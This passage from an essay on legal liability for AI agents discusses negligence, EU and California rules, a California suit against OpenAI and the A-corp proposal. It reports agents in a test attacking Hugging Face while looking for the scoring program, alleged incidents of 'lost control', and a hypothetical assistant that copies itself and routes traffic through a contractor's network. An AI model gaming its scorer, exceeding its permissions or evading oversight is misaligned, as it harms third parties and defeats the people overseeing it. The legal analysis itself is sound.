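In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that current AI systems lack intentions like ours. If liability always depended on intention, a company could avoid it by handing the work to a machine. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose holding the people and organisations behind AI systems to objective standards. A court might presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, given what it knew. Or it might require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

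For a modular agent, presuming that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences brings back the question of whose knowledge counts. Anything that had both facts could have foreseen the permanent loss, but no part had both. A duty of reasonable care avoids this problem because a court can ask what a careful firm would have done before letting an agent delete anything.

American judges sometimes put that question as a comparison, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947:

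```
failing to take a precaution is negligent if   B  <  p × L
```

B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose checking for a second copy costs $20, the chance of destroying irreplaceable records without the check is 1%, and the records are worth $100,000. The expected loss, pL, is $1,000, so the firm should have paid for the check. The calculation doesn't depend on what any part of the agent believed or wanted.

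The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) also assigns liability without regard to intention. It applies to products, including software, that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. If a defective component made the whole product defective, and the product's maker added the component or allowed it to be added, the makers of both are liable. The injured person can claim the full amount from either.

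A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product or the instructions of that product's maker. The planner's developer could use this defence by showing that the planner refuses to delete folder 7 when it has both facts. The defect would then be in how the parts were connected, which is the responsibility of the company that assembled the agent.

The directive wouldn't help the archive firm, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If folder 7 had held the only copies of customers' family photographs, the customers might have a claim, even though the same planning and the same call would have caused the loss.

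California has dealt more directly with Timaite and Castelle's worry that companies will blame their machines. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that something else caused the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another company was partly at fault. The firm could therefore still argue that the planner's developer had sold it a faulty planner.

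### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, though it knew the models were dangerous. The state's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable".

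The legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires the state to prove what any of the 700 attacking agents intended. METR's finding that most of them wanted to learn about the scorer could still be evidence of what OpenAI should have expected. If agents under pressure to score well often look for the scoring program, a company that sets such tests has a reason to guard that program.

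The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), they also allege that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI disputes the overall picture. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that have followed the attack.

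Pointing out that other labs have the same problem is a weak defence against a claim about safeguards, because a danger known throughout an industry is easier to foresee. The shared problem is a better reason for rules that cover every lab. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations name Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

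California wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. The maximum penalty for the two defendants together would be $400,000 if the court counts 80 incidents as the violations, or $3.5 million if it counts 700 attacking agents. It could be far higher if the court counts each person whom OpenAI allegedly misled.

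The court has not yet ruled on any of this, as far as news reports show. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 22 November Bonta was still explaining the reasons for the suit in a newsletter.

### Which AI did it?

All these rules hold people and companies liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, think that won't be enough once billions of agents are at work. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some AI in the chain had been routing the connection through a defence contractor's network. By then several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the change.

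Before a court can decide who pays, someone has to find out which AI acted and for whom. Arbel and colleagues divide this into two problems. **Thin identity** involves connecting an AI's action to a human or company that might be liable. **Thick identity** involves sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that misbehaved.

Thin identity is easy to establish in the archive example, where the firm ran the agent on its own account. It would be harder if the executor were a hired service that had passed the job to another service, which had since shut down.

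To explain thick identity, Arbel and colleagues describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the punishment. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is equally happy when either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. To deter them, a court would have to draw the boundaries between agents according to their goals, treating the twins as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second.

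The case for penalising an AI directly rests on an analogy with employees. When a shop assistant commits a murder, we punish the assistant and don't just sue the shop, because the assistant knew about the plan and could most easily have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents also make decisions that nobody reviews, and that they respond to penalties. An agent that needs money or computing power to reach its goal will avoid actions that lose it either one, whatever the goal is. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that the agents are conscious or feel anything when fined.

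### The A-corp

One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners' names are on record. A digital key links everything the company does to it. The AI that holds the key can issue narrower permissions to other AIs, for instance to read network settings but not change them. Anyone investigating a harmful act can then trace the permissions back to the key and the owners.

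Any act under an A-corp's credentials would be the A-corp's own, whichever part carried it out, because the law would recognize no other person inside it. An A-corp therefore couldn't escape liability as an ordinary company sometimes can, by showing that an employee's act had nothing to do with the job.

The A-corp doesn't require anyone to find the true boundaries of an AI agent beforehand. Arbel and colleagues expect the boundaries to form by themselves. An AI that controls an A-corp's money has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose parts work against each other will run out of money, so those that survive should each behave like a single agent.

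If the archive agent were an A-corp, the customers could sue it without finding out whether the planner or the executor was to blame. If it held $50,000 and the loss came to $100,000, they would recover half. The owners would lose only their stake, unless they had been at fault themselves or had deliberately kept the A-corp too poor to pay. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, though they are open to changing it. The limit would also encourage owners to put their riskiest agents in their poorest A-corps, so courts would have to police underfunded ones closely.

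Other objections concern the AIs inside an A-corp. *The Static Agent Assumption* accepts that existing law can't identify AI wrongdoers, but argues that the proposal wrongly treats AI agents as persistent, with stable and classifiable levels of intentionality. Arbel and colleagues can partly answer this, because the company is meant to last even when the AIs inside it don't. But a penalty can deter only if something retains information about it. If a new planner is started each day with no information about yesterday's fine, the owners may learn from the fine, but the planner won't.

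Selection also takes time. A badly organised A-corp may do a lot of harm before it runs out of money, and its owners can then start another.

Arbel and colleagues respond to two larger worries. The first is that an AI might behave well only until its A-corp was rich enough for it to misbehave. They answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can seize assets they can see. The second is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues think governments could manage this through taxes and limits on where A-corps may operate. Both answers assume that governments will still be able to enforce their rules against companies cleverer than they are, which is close to what the critics doubt.

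On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its congress a bill roughly like this proposal, which would create companies run by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel and colleagues respond that the danger comes from personhood without registration and disclosure, which they say the bill lacks. The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents cause, but would give victims no reliable way to find out which company's agents caused it.

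Under the bill, though, each company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. This makes the bill stricter on people than the A-corp, whose owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

### Which rules depend on where the intention is

Most current rules would give the same result even if philosophers agreed on whether the archive agent's intention belonged to the planner, the executor or the whole system.

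| Rule | Would the locus of the intention matter? |
| --- | --- |
| Negligence | No. A court asks what the firm could have foreseen and prevented |
| Public nuisance and unfair competition | No. California's claims concern OpenAI's own conduct |
| California's bar on the autonomy defence | No. It applies wherever the supposed autonomy is |
| EU product liability | No, but it matters which component was defective and why |
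| Innocent agency | Only if the law recognised guilty minds in machines |
| Collective knowledge | Only if courts extended it to software; it would then fit best if the whole system were the locus |
| The *Quoine* approach | Indirectly. The court has to find the program that made the decision before it can ask about that program's author |
| Penalties on the AI itself | Yes. They work only if they affect whatever pursues the goal |

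Proving that the intention was in the planner therefore does little to help the firm against a customer. It might help more against the planner's developer, when the companies argue over who should bear the cost, but even there the useful evidence would be about defects and contracts. Experts who looked for the decisive mistake could blame the planner, the executor or the runtime, depending on their rule for identifying it.

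Penalties on the AI itself are different because they are meant to change what it does. Suppose a regulator fines the archive agent $5,000 whenever it destroys an only copy. The fine is larger than the $3,200 saving, so an agent trying to save money should leave folder 7 alone. If the planner is the part pursuing the savings, it needs information about the fine and about deletions being permanent. Giving this information only to the executor would achieve nothing unless the executor could refuse. If the goal belongs to the loop as a whole, the fine's effect depends on the engineer who decides what the runtime passes along, and the simplest way to influence her is to fine the firm.
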